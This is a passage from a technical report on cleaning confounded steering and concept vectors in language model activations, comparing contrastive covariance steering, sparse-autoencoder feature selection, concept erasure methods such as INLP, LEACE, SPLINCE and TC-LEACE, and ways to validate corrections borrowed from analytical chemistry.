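Labels can help with a confound if we no longer require the removed scores to be uncorrelated with the labels. Wise and colleagues describe a filter that sorts the samples by reference value and takes the differences between neighbours, giving less weight to pairs whose values are further apart. It then removes the main directions of those differences. With yes-or-no labels, the equivalent is to remove the main directions of variation within each class.

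In the running example, each class varies only along b, so the filter gives a* without balanced data or nuisance labels. As with dynamic orthogonal projection, the filter can remove part of the concept if some frightening stories are more frightening than others.

One way to reduce this risk is to penalise only the variation that the target class shares with other classes, as Xenos and colleagues do in *contrastive covariance steering*.

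### Contrastive covariance steering

The method starts from grand-mean centring. Let μ be the grand mean and δ_c the displacement of class c from it. The *scatter* of class c is

S_c = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the class = Σ_c + δ_c δ_cᵀ

where Σ_c is the covariance within the class. For a target class t, the method computes

A = S_t − γ × (average of S_c over the other classes)

For any direction u of length 1, uᵀAu is the target's mean squared score along u, minus γ times the other classes' average. The k leading eigenvectors of A are the perpendicular directions for which this difference is largest. With these as the columns of a matrix W, the steering vector is

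v = WWᵀ δ_t

Xenos and colleagues call the weight r, but I use γ because r already stands for a correlation. When γ is zero, the method keeps the directions in which the target scatters most, regardless of the other classes. When γ is large, it favours directions in which the other classes hardly scatter. The method keeps k directions, at most 32 in the experiments, and discards the rest, whereas in EPO k is the number of directions removed and thousands are kept.

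We can see the effect of γ in the running example by treating fear as one of many concepts. Suppose 75% of the frightening stories take place at sea, compared with 50% of the texts for every other concept, and none of those other texts is frightening. The displacement of the frightening class is then about (1.1, 0.8). With k = 1, the method gives:

| Weight γ | Direction | Change in the nuisance per unit of concept added |
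|---|---|---|
| No filter | (1.1, 0.8) | +0.50 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | +1.00 |
| 1 | (1.20, 1) | +0.36 |
| 1.83 | (0.75, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.43, 1) | −0.26 |
| 10 | (0.10, 1) | −0.52 |
| Very large | (0, 1) | −0.60 |

Without a penalty, the filter doubles the confound, because the frightening stories vary most along a mixture of fear and sea. A very large penalty gives the orthogonal projection, which overcorrects when we steer. A penalty of about 1.83 gives the encoding direction exactly. Nobody could know this value in advance, but Xenos and colleagues tune γ and k for each concept by how well the vector steers, which may find a good compromise.

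### How well it steers

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in four domains. AxBench has 50 varied concepts, such as words related to fishing, and scores from 0 to 2. The other domains are the Big Five personality traits, seven emotions and truthful answers to questions, all with scores up to 100. The scores for Gemma were:

| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
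|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Best of five other steering methods | 85.7 | 0.53 | 76.7 | 78.4 |
| Contrastive covariance, γ = 1 and k = 32 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The tuned version beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and domain. On AxBench it scored 75% to 151% higher than the difference of means, though a plain instruction in the prompt did better. Tuning two extra settings for each concept gave it an advantage over most of the other methods. But the version with fixed settings also beat the other methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, so tuning doesn't explain most of the gain.

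The advantage of contrastive covariance steering partly depends on how much loss of fluency and relevance we accept. The personality and emotion scores count only steering strengths at which both remain above 85 out of 100. With a threshold of 90, its average improvement in personality fell from 29% to 17%, compared with 25% for Linear-AcT, a rival method (Linear-AcT's average leaves out one trait in Gemma that never met the threshold). On emotion, contrastive covariance steering stayed ahead at every threshold. In a separate AxBench study, 23 human raters ranked five methods in the same order as the AI judge, with contrastive covariance steering first.

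An ablation on AxBench tested the projection separately from the centring. Projection raised the score of the ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 and that of the grand-mean displacement by 0.17 to 0.19. It also held up when the researchers planted a topic confound. Some of the benefit may not come from removing confounds, because keeping at most 32 directions also discards a lot of estimation noise. In 7 of the 36 combinations of model with emotion or trait, tuning chose γ = 0, so the best version didn't penalise the other classes.

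### Why two classes are a special case

If there are only two classes, their displacements from the grand mean are δ and −δ. The term δδᵀ is then the same in both scatter matrices, and with γ = 1 it cancels:

A = Σ_t − Σ_other

The method now keeps the directions along which the target class varies more internally, regardless of the difference between the class averages. It keeps them even if the concept is equally strong in every target text and so contributes nothing to that variation.

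This may have happened with the truthfulness data. If truthful and untruthful sentences were the only two classes, the displacement cancelled in five of the six tuned versions, where tuning chose γ = 1. Steering still worked well, so the directions in which truthful sentences vary more must have been useful for the task.

These may not be directions for truth, though, because the score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones and can rise even if only informativeness improves. In one example, unsteered Qwen responded to a question about who collects baby teeth with "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative. The steered model explained that the fairies are a myth. The vector may therefore have made answers more informative instead of more truthful.

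Using more classes reduces the problem. With K classes, the other displacements sum to −δ_t, so they average −δ_t/(K − 1). The penalty on the concept's own displacement can then be as small as γ/(K − 1)² times its squared length, or γ/36 times for seven classes. This fits another ablation, in which Xenos and colleagues varied the number of comparison concepts. Adding 5 to 10 concepts to a single concept-free class improved the AxBench score markedly. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 concepts and fell with 50. They suggest that a larger pool may bring in noise or concepts correlated with the target.

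### Selecting features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to decide what to keep. It approximates an activation as

h ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ + constant

where each dⱼ is a learned direction and most of the strengths fⱼ are zero. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, average each fⱼ over the positive texts and over the negative texts. They keep the k features with the largest absolute difference, set the rest to zero and rebuild every activation. They also add back the original approximation error, then compute a difference of means or train a linear probe as usual.

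The resulting difference of means is

Σ (f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻) dⱼ + difference in average error

where the sum includes only the k selected features. The filter drops the smallest terms, many of which may be chance differences between the two sets of texts. It doesn't drop confounds. If 75% of the frightening stories but only 25% of the calm ones take place at sea, a feature for the sea will have one of the largest differences. The error term can also carry any confound that the autoencoder failed to capture.

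Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including refusal and sycophancy, with 50 questions for each. Their success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the behaviour. They emphasise the best k for each behaviour, and by that measure the filter improved the difference of means for five behaviours and the probe for four. But choosing the best of four results on the test questions favours the filter. Averaging their success rates over the six behaviours at each fixed k gives a weaker picture:

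| Direction | No filter | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

The difference of means improved by at most 3.7 percentage points, or 11 answers out of 300. The probe got worse at every k. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for the difference of means across three behaviours rose from 10.7% to 16.0% at k = 50 but hardly changed at the other three values of k.

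Zhao and colleagues also added the discarded features back at up to 12 times a base scale, and steering generally got worse. Large amounts of this variation are therefore harmful, but the natural amount may do little damage. The method requires a sparse autoencoder trained on the model being steered, so taking a difference of means from more texts may be an easier way to reduce the same noise.

### When greater variation is not the concept

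Contrastive covariance steering depends on the comparison classes containing the nuisance, because it cannot distinguish the concept from a nuisance that occurs only in the target class. Suppose that 75% of the frightening stories take place at sea, as before, but the texts for all the other concepts are set on land. The other classes then have no scatter along b, so there is nothing to penalise. Adding the displacement raises the nuisance by 1.5 units per unit of concept without the filter, and by 1.8 units with the filter and k = 1, whatever the value of γ.

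The opposite error occurs when other classes share part of the concept. If the target is anger and the comparison classes include fear and surprise, the penalty may remove the arousal that all three share, much as in Kuli's experiment with the angry voice. This could explain why tuning sometimes chose γ = 0 for emotions, but so could random variation in the tuning.

The way researchers collect texts can also make one class vary more than another. Frightening stories from ten websites will probably differ more in style than calm stories from one. Prompt length is a particular danger because Xenos and colleagues average over all the tokens of a prompt, including the first, where massive activations can magnify differences in length. A positive γ penalises variation in length that is equal across classes, so the filter may remove it, but if the target prompts vary more in length than the others,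 the filter may keep that variation as though it were the concept.

The comparison classes should therefore come from the same sources as the target and have similar ranges of topic, style and length. It would also help to leave out concepts that overlap with the target, such as "terror" when the target is "fear".

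## Concept erasure and the cleaning of a direction

*Concept erasure* uses labels for the nuisance to change every activation, so that no linear classifier can predict the nuisance from the result. The corrections described so far instead produce one cleaner vector or calibration. An employer might erase gender so that a program for screening CVs can't use it, and an interpretability researcher might erase a property to see how much worse the model performs without it. Papers on erasure use "concept" for the property they remove. In this report, that property is the nuisance z, and erasure should preserve the concept y.

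We can also use an eraser to clean a concept direction. We erase the nuisance from the training activations, then take the difference of means for the concept as usual. Depending on the eraser, the new direction can be better than the old one, worse, or identical.

### One classifier after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the nuisance, then projects the classifier's weight vector out of all the activations. This repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues compare INLP to partial least squares, which also finds its directions one at a time.

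They tried it on static word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before erasure, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between the vectors of word pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7%.

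INLP needs many rounds partly because it removes detecting directions. In the running example, the perfect detector for the nuisance is (1, −0.75). Projecting it out leaves

(y + 0.6z) a

so the nuisance is still there, and a new classifier can guess it in three texts out of four. A second round removes the only remaining direction, and the concept goes with it.

A large space has more dimensions to remove before none are left, but INLP is similarly wasteful there. When Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, erased parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while their own method removed 17. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested *mean projection*, a single projection along the difference of means for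 the nuisance. It erased gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

The extra information INLP removes matters most when researchers erase a property to find out whether a model uses it. If the model gets worse, the cause may be losing the extra information rather than the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) recommend mean projection or LEACE for such experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*.

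### LEACE and the smallest possible change

*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) replaces the repeated training with a formula. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can't predict z if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of z. This condition holds exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

Equal averages are enough because any linear score then has the same average in both classes. With a convex training loss, such as that of logistic regression, replacing the scores in each class with their average never increases the loss. So a constant guess does at least as well as any linear classifier.

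Let c = Cov(h, z), which for a yes-or-no label points along the difference of means for the nuisance. An eraser that multiplies activations by a matrix M only has to satisfy Mc = 0. Many matrices do, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, by mean squared distance:

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto Σ^(−1/2) c. The multiplication by Σ^(−1/2) is called *whitening*. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. LEACE then picks out the component that correlates with the label, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. For a single label, this simplifies to

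h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · c)] c, with w = Σ⁻¹c

The vector w is the least-squares probe for z, so LEACE measures the nuisance along w and subtracts it along c. This is much like the rule that used one direction to measure a concept and another to change it.

The guarantee doesn't depend on whitening, since mean projection also gives zero covariance. But mean projection removes an activation's whole component along c, including anything else that overlaps with c. Belrose and colleagues give an example with two entries, x₁ and x₁ + z, where x₁ and z are independent and each is +1 or −1. Only the second entry carries information about z. Mean projection sets that entry to zero, which also deletes a copy of x₁, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first entry to remove only z from the second, replacing x₁ + z with x₁, for a mean squared change of 1. This projection is *oblique*,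 because it moves points along c onto a line that isn't at right angles to c.

The difference is large in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, fitting the erasure at each layer after applying it to the earlier ones. In LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method equivalent to mean projection for yes-or-no labels. Guessing each token from its overall frequency gives 2.90, so with the second method the model predicted worse than one that ignores context. Erasing random directions did not change the loss.

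*MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a steering vector is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and are white. Real activations are far from white, as the dominant component in the Qwen models showed.

Whitening also has drawbacks. An oblique projection can make activations longer, and in early experiments with LEACE they sometimes grew without limit from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection. Whitening also depends on the covariance matrix Σ, which has more than eight million distinct values when activations have 4,096 entries, so a few hundred texts can't determine it.

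### What erasure takes from a correlated concept

Suppose we want to erase gender from biographies of surgeons and nurses without damaging the information about profession. Let y be +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and z be +1 for men and −1 for women. As in the running example, 75% of the surgeons are men and 75% of the nurses are women. The covariance with gender is then c = b + 0.5a, which includes half of the profession direction a.

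Without noise, LEACE estimates z perfectly and leaves (y − 0.5z) a, the same residuals as label regression. Half the difference of means for profession is now 0.75a, so erasure has removed a quarter of the signal. In general it removes a fraction r² of the signal, which is 81% when the correlation r is 0.9. The loss is in the typical cases. Male surgeons end up at 0.5a and female nurses at −0.5a, while female surgeons are at 1.5a and male nurses at −1.5a. With noise, a classifier will mostly confuse male surgeons with female nurses, and these two groups make up three quarters of the biographies.

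*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The two labels have a correlation of 0.54, calculated from the paper's counts. Before erasure, a linear probe ranked a treated collapsed lung above an image with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube 95% of the time, and an untreated one 89% of the time. After LEACE erased the tube concept, these rates fell to 61% for treated cases and 81% for untreated ones. The probe's AUROC over all images fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

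INLP has the same problem. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets after using INLP to erase whether each tweet was in African American or Standard American English. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, erasure lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets were in the other, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss is harmless, because the original classifier could use dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 76% reached without erasure when dialect was no help, so the erasure probably removed part of the sentiment signal too.

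The loss is smaller when the labels are less closely related. In a collection of real biographies with 28 professions, LEACE lowered the accuracy of predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also lowered the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. In a separate experiment, INLP with 300 classifiers lowered accuracy more, from 80.9% to 75.2%, with a similar benefit.

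### When the probe points the wrong way

Relying on a trained classifier creates a further problem for INLP. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* first proves that probes pick up correlated features, then proves what happens when INLP removes the direction such a probe has learned.

Suppose an activation is (p, g), where p encodes profession and g encodes gender, and the gender probe has the slanted weights (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting the weights out changes the first entry to

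0.64p − 0.48g

A profession classifier that uses only the first entry didn't depend on gender before, but now it does. For two people with p = 0.5, one with g = 1 and the other with g = −1, the first entries become −0.16 and 0.80, so the classifier assigns them to different professions. Later rounds can't undo this mixing, and enough of them can destroy the representation.

Experiments on four datasets agree with the proof. As the correlation between labels rose, INLP removed more of the main-task features, until the classifier did no better than chance. Even when the original classifier didn't use the nuisance, INLP produced a classifier that either used the nuisance or was less accurate than the original.

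LEACE doesn't train a classifier, but the direction c = b + ra is also slanted whenever the labels are correlated. A better algorithm can't fix this if it is given only the nuisance label. Weighting the texts to balance the labels removes the slant.

### Keeping the covariance with the target

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit the damage by using both sets of labels. Their method, SPLINCE, requires a matrix M that satisfies

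M Cov(h, z) = 0 and M Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

SPLINCE picks the matrix that changes the activations least while meeting two conditions. The first, which LEACE also uses, removes the activations' covariance with the nuisance concept, and the second preserves their covariance with the target label. Both can hold only if the two covariances point in different directions, so SPLINCE can't separate labels that always occur together.

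Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on two classification tasks: recognising professors' biographies after erasing gender, and recognising toxic comments after erasing language (English, German or French). They varied the correlation between the task label and the erased concept in the training data, then tested on data without that correlation. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and the method equivalent to mean projection by a wider margin, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-classified group.

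They also proved that all three methods give identical predictions if we retrain the classifier without a penalty on large weights. This is because each method sends the same direction c to zero, and an invertible map converts the activations left by one method into those left by another. SPLINCE's advantage in these experiments therefore comes from the penalty. A penalised classifier favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and SPLINCE probably helps by keeping that variation large along the target's direction.

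The choice of eraser also matters when nobody retrains the next layer, as in a language model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They erased the stereotype score at the last layer and tried to preserve the factual one. The table gives the factor by which the odds changed per unit of each score, where 1 means no effect:

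| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Factual: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the effect of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. Holstege and colleagues count a larger factual effect as better, and by that standard SPLINCE does better every time. If the aim is to leave the use of facts unchanged, LEACE came closer in both Llama 2 models, and SPLINCE came closer only in Llama 3. Keeping a covariance fixed doesn't guarantee that the model's output responds to it as before.

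In a second test, the models had to work out which of two professions a pronoun referred to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods did in two of the three models. It sometimes fails in the middle layers, which is a drawback because researchers often steer there.

### Why SPLINCE can't clean a difference of means

For a yes-or-no concept, the difference of means is a multiple of Cov(h, y), which is exactly what SPLINCE preserves. In the running example, it has to satisfy

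M(1.3, 0.4) = (0, 0) and M(1.1, 0.8) = (1.1, 0.8)

After erasure, each activation is (1.1, 0.8) multiplied by (y − 0.5z)/0.75. No linear classifier trained on these activations can predict whether a story takes place at sea, but half the difference of means for fear is still (1.1, 0.8). Like orthogonal signal correction, SPLINCE leaves the confounded vector unchanged.

Holstege and colleagues mention that their method can preserve any other direction that differs from c. We could use it to preserve the encoding direction a, but we would first need an estimate of a, and that estimate would already be the clean direction we want.

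### Erasing only within each class

He and colleagues prove that complete linear erasure can't preserve a clean concept score when the labels are correlated. A score that depended on profession alone would be correlated with gender, because men and women in the sample have different professions on average. Complete erasure removes all linear correlation with gender, so any score for profession that survives must also respond to gender in a way that cancels the correlation. In the running example, every surviving score is a multiple of y − 0.5z.

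This also explains why the difference between men and women rose again, from 0.084 to 0.158, when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased biography activations. LEACE equalises the average activations for men and women over all biographies, but not among nurses or among surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2020 and trained each round of INLP on a single, randomly chosen profession.

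He and colleagues apply a similar idea to LEACE. Their *task-conditional* version, TC-LEACE, removes only the covariance between activations and nuisance among examples with the same task label. On the chest X-rays, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.042 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.176 after LEACE. Among images with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube about equally well after either method, with an AUROC of 0.767 for TC-LEACE and 0.771 for LEACE. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the attributes were strongly related. Its average advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

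TC-LEACE suits its purpose of protecting privacy. Anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can already guess that there may be a tube, so hiding that link would add no privacy. In a concept direction, however, that link is the confound we want to remove. In the running example without noise, TC-LEACE gives the same result as orthogonal signal correction, y(a + 0.5b), which still contains the confound.

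Noise changes some of these results. The next table gives half the difference of means for the concept after each eraser has removed the nuisance, both without noise and with noise of variance 0.25 in each entry. The last column gives the change in the nuisance per unit of concept when we steer with the noisy version.

| Eraser | Without noise | With noise | Nuisance per unit of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
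| None | (1.1, 0.8) | (1.1, 0.8) | +0.50 |
| Mean projection | (−0.13, 0.42) | (−0.13, 0.42) | −0.85 |
| LEACE | (0.45, 0.6) | (0.17, 0.51) | −0.34 |
| LEACE with known labels | (0.45, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.6) | 0 |
| SPLINCE | (1.1, 0.8) | (1.1, 0.8) | +0.50 |
| TC-LEACE | (1.1, 0.8) | (0.79, 0.8) | +0.19 |

Ordinary LEACE overcorrects when there is noise because it has to estimate z from the activation. Frightening stories are more often set at sea, so the estimate relies partly on fear, and the subtraction also removes some fear. Belrose and colleagues also give a version for known labels, which subtracts the effect of the true label and is the same as label regression. It recovers the encoding direction in both columns. Since we have the nuisance labels for the training texts, this is the version to use for cleaning a steering vector. Ordinary LEACE is for new activations without labels.

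The version with known labels is a poor way to hide the nuisance, though. He and colleagues tried a similar correction on the X-rays, and it made the tube easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis than it had been in the original activations. The amount subtracted depends on the true label, so the subtraction can add information about that label.

### Recovering what erasure removed

Two classes can still be told apart after LEACE has made their averages equal. In the running example, stories at sea end up at 0.5a or −1.5a, and stories on land at 1.5a or −0.5a. Both groups average zero, but a classifier that can treat the four points separately identifies the setting every time. Even a threshold set by hand at zero is right for 75% of the stories, because the sign of the score still gives y, and y agrees with z that often. LEACE's guarantee covers classifiers trained with a convex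 loss, so it doesn't rule out a threshold like this one.

The same thing happens in real data. After INLP, linear classifiers did no better than chance at recovering gender from the word vectors, but a small neural network recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. After LEACE, linear classifiers got average AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.55 on new images from the celebrity photographs, while small neural networks got 0.86 to 0.90.

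Both methods are meant to block only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the property. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activation could contain the property in encrypted form. They also argue that networks seem to represent many features linearly, so linear erasure may be enough to affect a model. Prediction loss rose substantially when they erased part-of-speech information, which supports this argument, at least for grammar.

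Other methods try to erase nonlinear information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the classes' full distributions, not just their averages, and erases more as it keeps fewer dimensions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erase gradually to measure how much useful information is lost at each step. They find that less is lost in more capable models, whose representations separate properties better. Simai and Ravfogel (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder that receives the nuisance label separately, so there is less reason for its internal code to contain the nuisance. By changing the label, they can also convert an activation from one value of the nuisance to another.

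Nonlinear recovery of an erased property matters little for cleaning a single direction, because a dot product is a linear score. It does matter for the claim that a model can no longer use the property, because the layers after the erasure are nonlinear.

### The methods side by side

The last column of this table shows what happens to a confounded difference of means, a + rb, when the method works as intended. As before, a* is the part of a at right angles to b.

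| Method | Data needed | What it removes | Effect on a + rb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | General text, or texts for other concepts | The shared offset | Confound stays |
| Balancing or weighting | Matched texts or nuisance labels | The correlation in the data | Becomes a |
| Orthogonal projection | The direction b | Everything along b | Becomes a* |
| Label regression, or LEACE with known labels | Concept and nuisance labels | The average effect of the nuisance label | Becomes a, after rescaling |
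| Components of neutral text | Texts without the concept | The directions of greatest variance | Becomes a* if they include b |
| External parameter orthogonalisation | Rewrites of the same passages | The directions in which rewrites differ | Becomes a* |
| Soft removal | Rewrites of the same passages | Part of the variation along those directions | Moves towards a* |
| Orthogonal signal correction | Concept labels | Variation uncorrelated with the concept | Unchanged |
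| Contrastive covariance steering | Labelled texts for several concepts | Directions that vary as much in other classes | From a larger confound to a*, depending on γ |
| Feature selection with a sparse autoencoder | Concept labels and an autoencoder | Features with small differences | Less noise, confound stays |
| INLP | Nuisance labels | The weights of successive classifiers | Loses more of the concept each round |
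| Mean projection | Nuisance labels | Everything along b + ra | Confound changes sign |
| LEACE | Nuisance labels | The estimated effect of the nuisance | Close to a if activations predict the nuisance well, otherwise overcorrected |
| SPLINCE | Concept and nuisance labels | Covariance with the nuisance | Unchanged |
| TC-LEACE | Concept and nuisance labels | Covariance with the nuisance within each class | Unchanged without noise, otherwise partly corrected |

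## How to test whether a correction worked

We don't know the true encoding directions in real activations, so we have to use a corrected vector's performance as a probe and in steering to infer whether it equals a, a* or something else. This takes several tests, because a bad direction can pass almost any single one. For example, a random direction would pass a test that only checked for a weak response to the sea, and the confounded direction (1.1, 0.8) would pass one that only checked for a response to fear.

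### Varying the nuisance

Spectroscopists have agreed rules for finding out whether a reading still depends on something it shouldn't. The Bureau of Indian Standards, in *Animal Feeding Stuffs, Cereals and Milled Cereal Products* (2023), adopts the international guidelines for near-infrared measurements of grain and feed. These require at least 20 samples that played no part in the calibration, such as a new crop, and they define three main statistics. Each has a counterpart for a probe that scores several versions of the same passages:

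| Statistic | For a calibration | For a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Average difference between reference value and estimate | Average shift in score when only the nuisance changes |
| Slope | Slope of the reference values against the estimates, ideally 1 | Whether the score rises equally fast with the concept in every version |
| Standard error of prediction | Spread of the differences around the bias | Spread of the shifts between passages |

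The guidelines also call for separate validation at each temperature, and an experiment with apples shows why. Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving robustness to temperature change of a NIR model*, calibrated a model on apples at 20 °C and tested it on six other groups of 20 apples at temperatures from 5 to 30 °C. Without correction, the typical error was 1.18 percentage points of soluble solids, but the bias over all six groups was only 0.12. At a constant 20 °C the typical error was 0.49, so most of the 1.18 must come from temperature. Cold and warm apples probably had errors of opposite sign, which cancelled in the average. For a language model, we should likewise calculate the shift separately for each length or format.

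We should test the correction at some levels of the nuisance variable that we didn't use to find the nuisance directions. If we found the directions from passages of 100, 200 and 400 words, we should test at 50, 300 and 1,000 words. A projection removes a linear effect at every level, but a nonlinear effect may reappear outside the range we used. Under the guidelines, a calibration is valid only for the range and conditions of its validation samples.

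A test with few samples can easily miss a real bias. With 20 samples, a bias has to exceed 48% of the standard error of prediction to differ significantly from zero. Suppose the shift in a probe's score varies between passages with a standard deviation of half the gap between the classes. With 20 passages, an average shift of 23% of the gap would not be significant, even though it is larger than the 12 to 17% that Klein measured for the first person. With 500 passages, the threshold for significance falls to about 4%. It is therefore better to report the shift with its uncertainty than to report only that it was not significant.

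A correction can remove all the bias and still do harm. When Acharya and colleagues tested their sucrose calibration on warm solutions, orthogonal signal correction removed the bias but increased the error that remained after the bias was subtracted. We have to vary the analyte to detect this kind of damage.

### Adding a known amount of the concept

Chemists check for lost signal by *spike recovery*. They measure a sample, add a known amount of the analyte (the spike) and measure again:

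recovery = (second reading − first reading) / amount added

*Use of the terms "recovery" and "apparent recovery" in analytical procedures* (Thorburn Burns, Danzer and Townshend, 2002) distinguishes two quantities that chemists often confuse. *Recovery* is the share of the analyte that survives a step such as extraction. *Apparent recovery* is the ratio above when the readings come from a calibration. If an extraction loses 20% of the analyte from calibration and test samples alike, the recovery is 80%, but the apparent recovery is 100%.

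Projection behaves the same way. In the running example, a* has 80% of the length of a. We divide by the squared length of a* to estimate y, so the estimate still rises by exactly one unit when we add one unit of the concept. The apparent recovery is 100% at every angle between a and b, even at 10°, where the error is 5.8 times as large as at 90°. To see the loss, we need to compare the rise in the score with the noise.

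If the noise is equal in every entry, the simplest way to make the directions comparable is to scale them all to length 1. One unit of fear then raises the score by 0.96 along the confounded direction, 1 along a and 0.8 along a*. One unit of the sea raises it by 0.81, 0.6 and 0, respectively. With real activations, we can divide each rise by the standard deviation of the score among passages with the same concept and nuisance.

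Thorburn Burns and colleagues warn that a perfect result from a single spike is weak evidence, and they recommend testing a range of amounts. If an instrument always reads two units too high, the error is in the readings both before and after the spike, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Spiking into Aqueous Samples* (2026) warns that a method may recover the spike and the natural analyte differently, because the natural analyte may be bound to particles in the sample while the spike is not. It also warns that spiking an extract tests only the steps after the extraction. In a language model, we can also choose where to add the spike. If we add a vector v to the activation at the layer where we read the score, the score rises by w · v, which we could have calculated without running the model. Adding the spike to the input text also tests how the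 model turns words into activations.

### Planting a nuisance, and planting the concept

The closest experiment to a spike so far planted a nuisance instead. This is the one in which Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the examples for ten AxBench concepts from a single topic. They found the topics by clustering the activations, and they also made a training set of equal size with the natural mix. Besides the plain displacement from the grand mean and the version without the known topic direction, they tested contrastive covariance steering:

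| Direction | Steering score, natural mix | Steering score, skewed | Cosine with the topic, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean displacement | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Known topic removed | not applicable | 0.583 | 0 |

In the skewed data, the filter closed 86% of the gap between the plain direction and the one with the topic removed, without using topic labels. Part of that gain is unrelated to the planted topic, because the filtered direction also steered better than the plain one with the natural mix. It is fairer to compare each method's score on the natural mix with its score on the skewed data. The plain direction lost 0.26 and the filtered one about 0.07, so the filter removed most of the damage. The low cosine alone would not have shown this, since a random direction would also have a cosine near zero.

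The planted topics came from clustering the activations, so they are guaranteed to be easy to separate in activation space. A filter that removes such a topic might still miss a subtler nuisance, such as sentence length. Steering still worked after filtering, so some of the concept survived, but we can't calculate from this experiment what fraction did.

We could fill that gap by adding known amounts of the concept to text. We would take 100 calm stories of 20 sentences each, half set at sea and half on land, and make versions with one, two or four sentences replaced by frightening ones. The new sentences should fit the story and be as long as the ones they replace. People who don't know the design should rate how frightening each version is. If the correction worked, the direction's score should rise with the number of frightening sentences, and at the same rate at sea and on land.

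We won't know exactly how much fear each sentence adds to the average activation, because each sentence also affects how the model represents later ones. That unknown amount cancels when we take the ratio of the score increases along two directions on the same stories. If the score rises by 1.2 standard deviations of the noise along the raw direction and by 0.9 along the corrected direction, the correction kept 75% of the usable signal.

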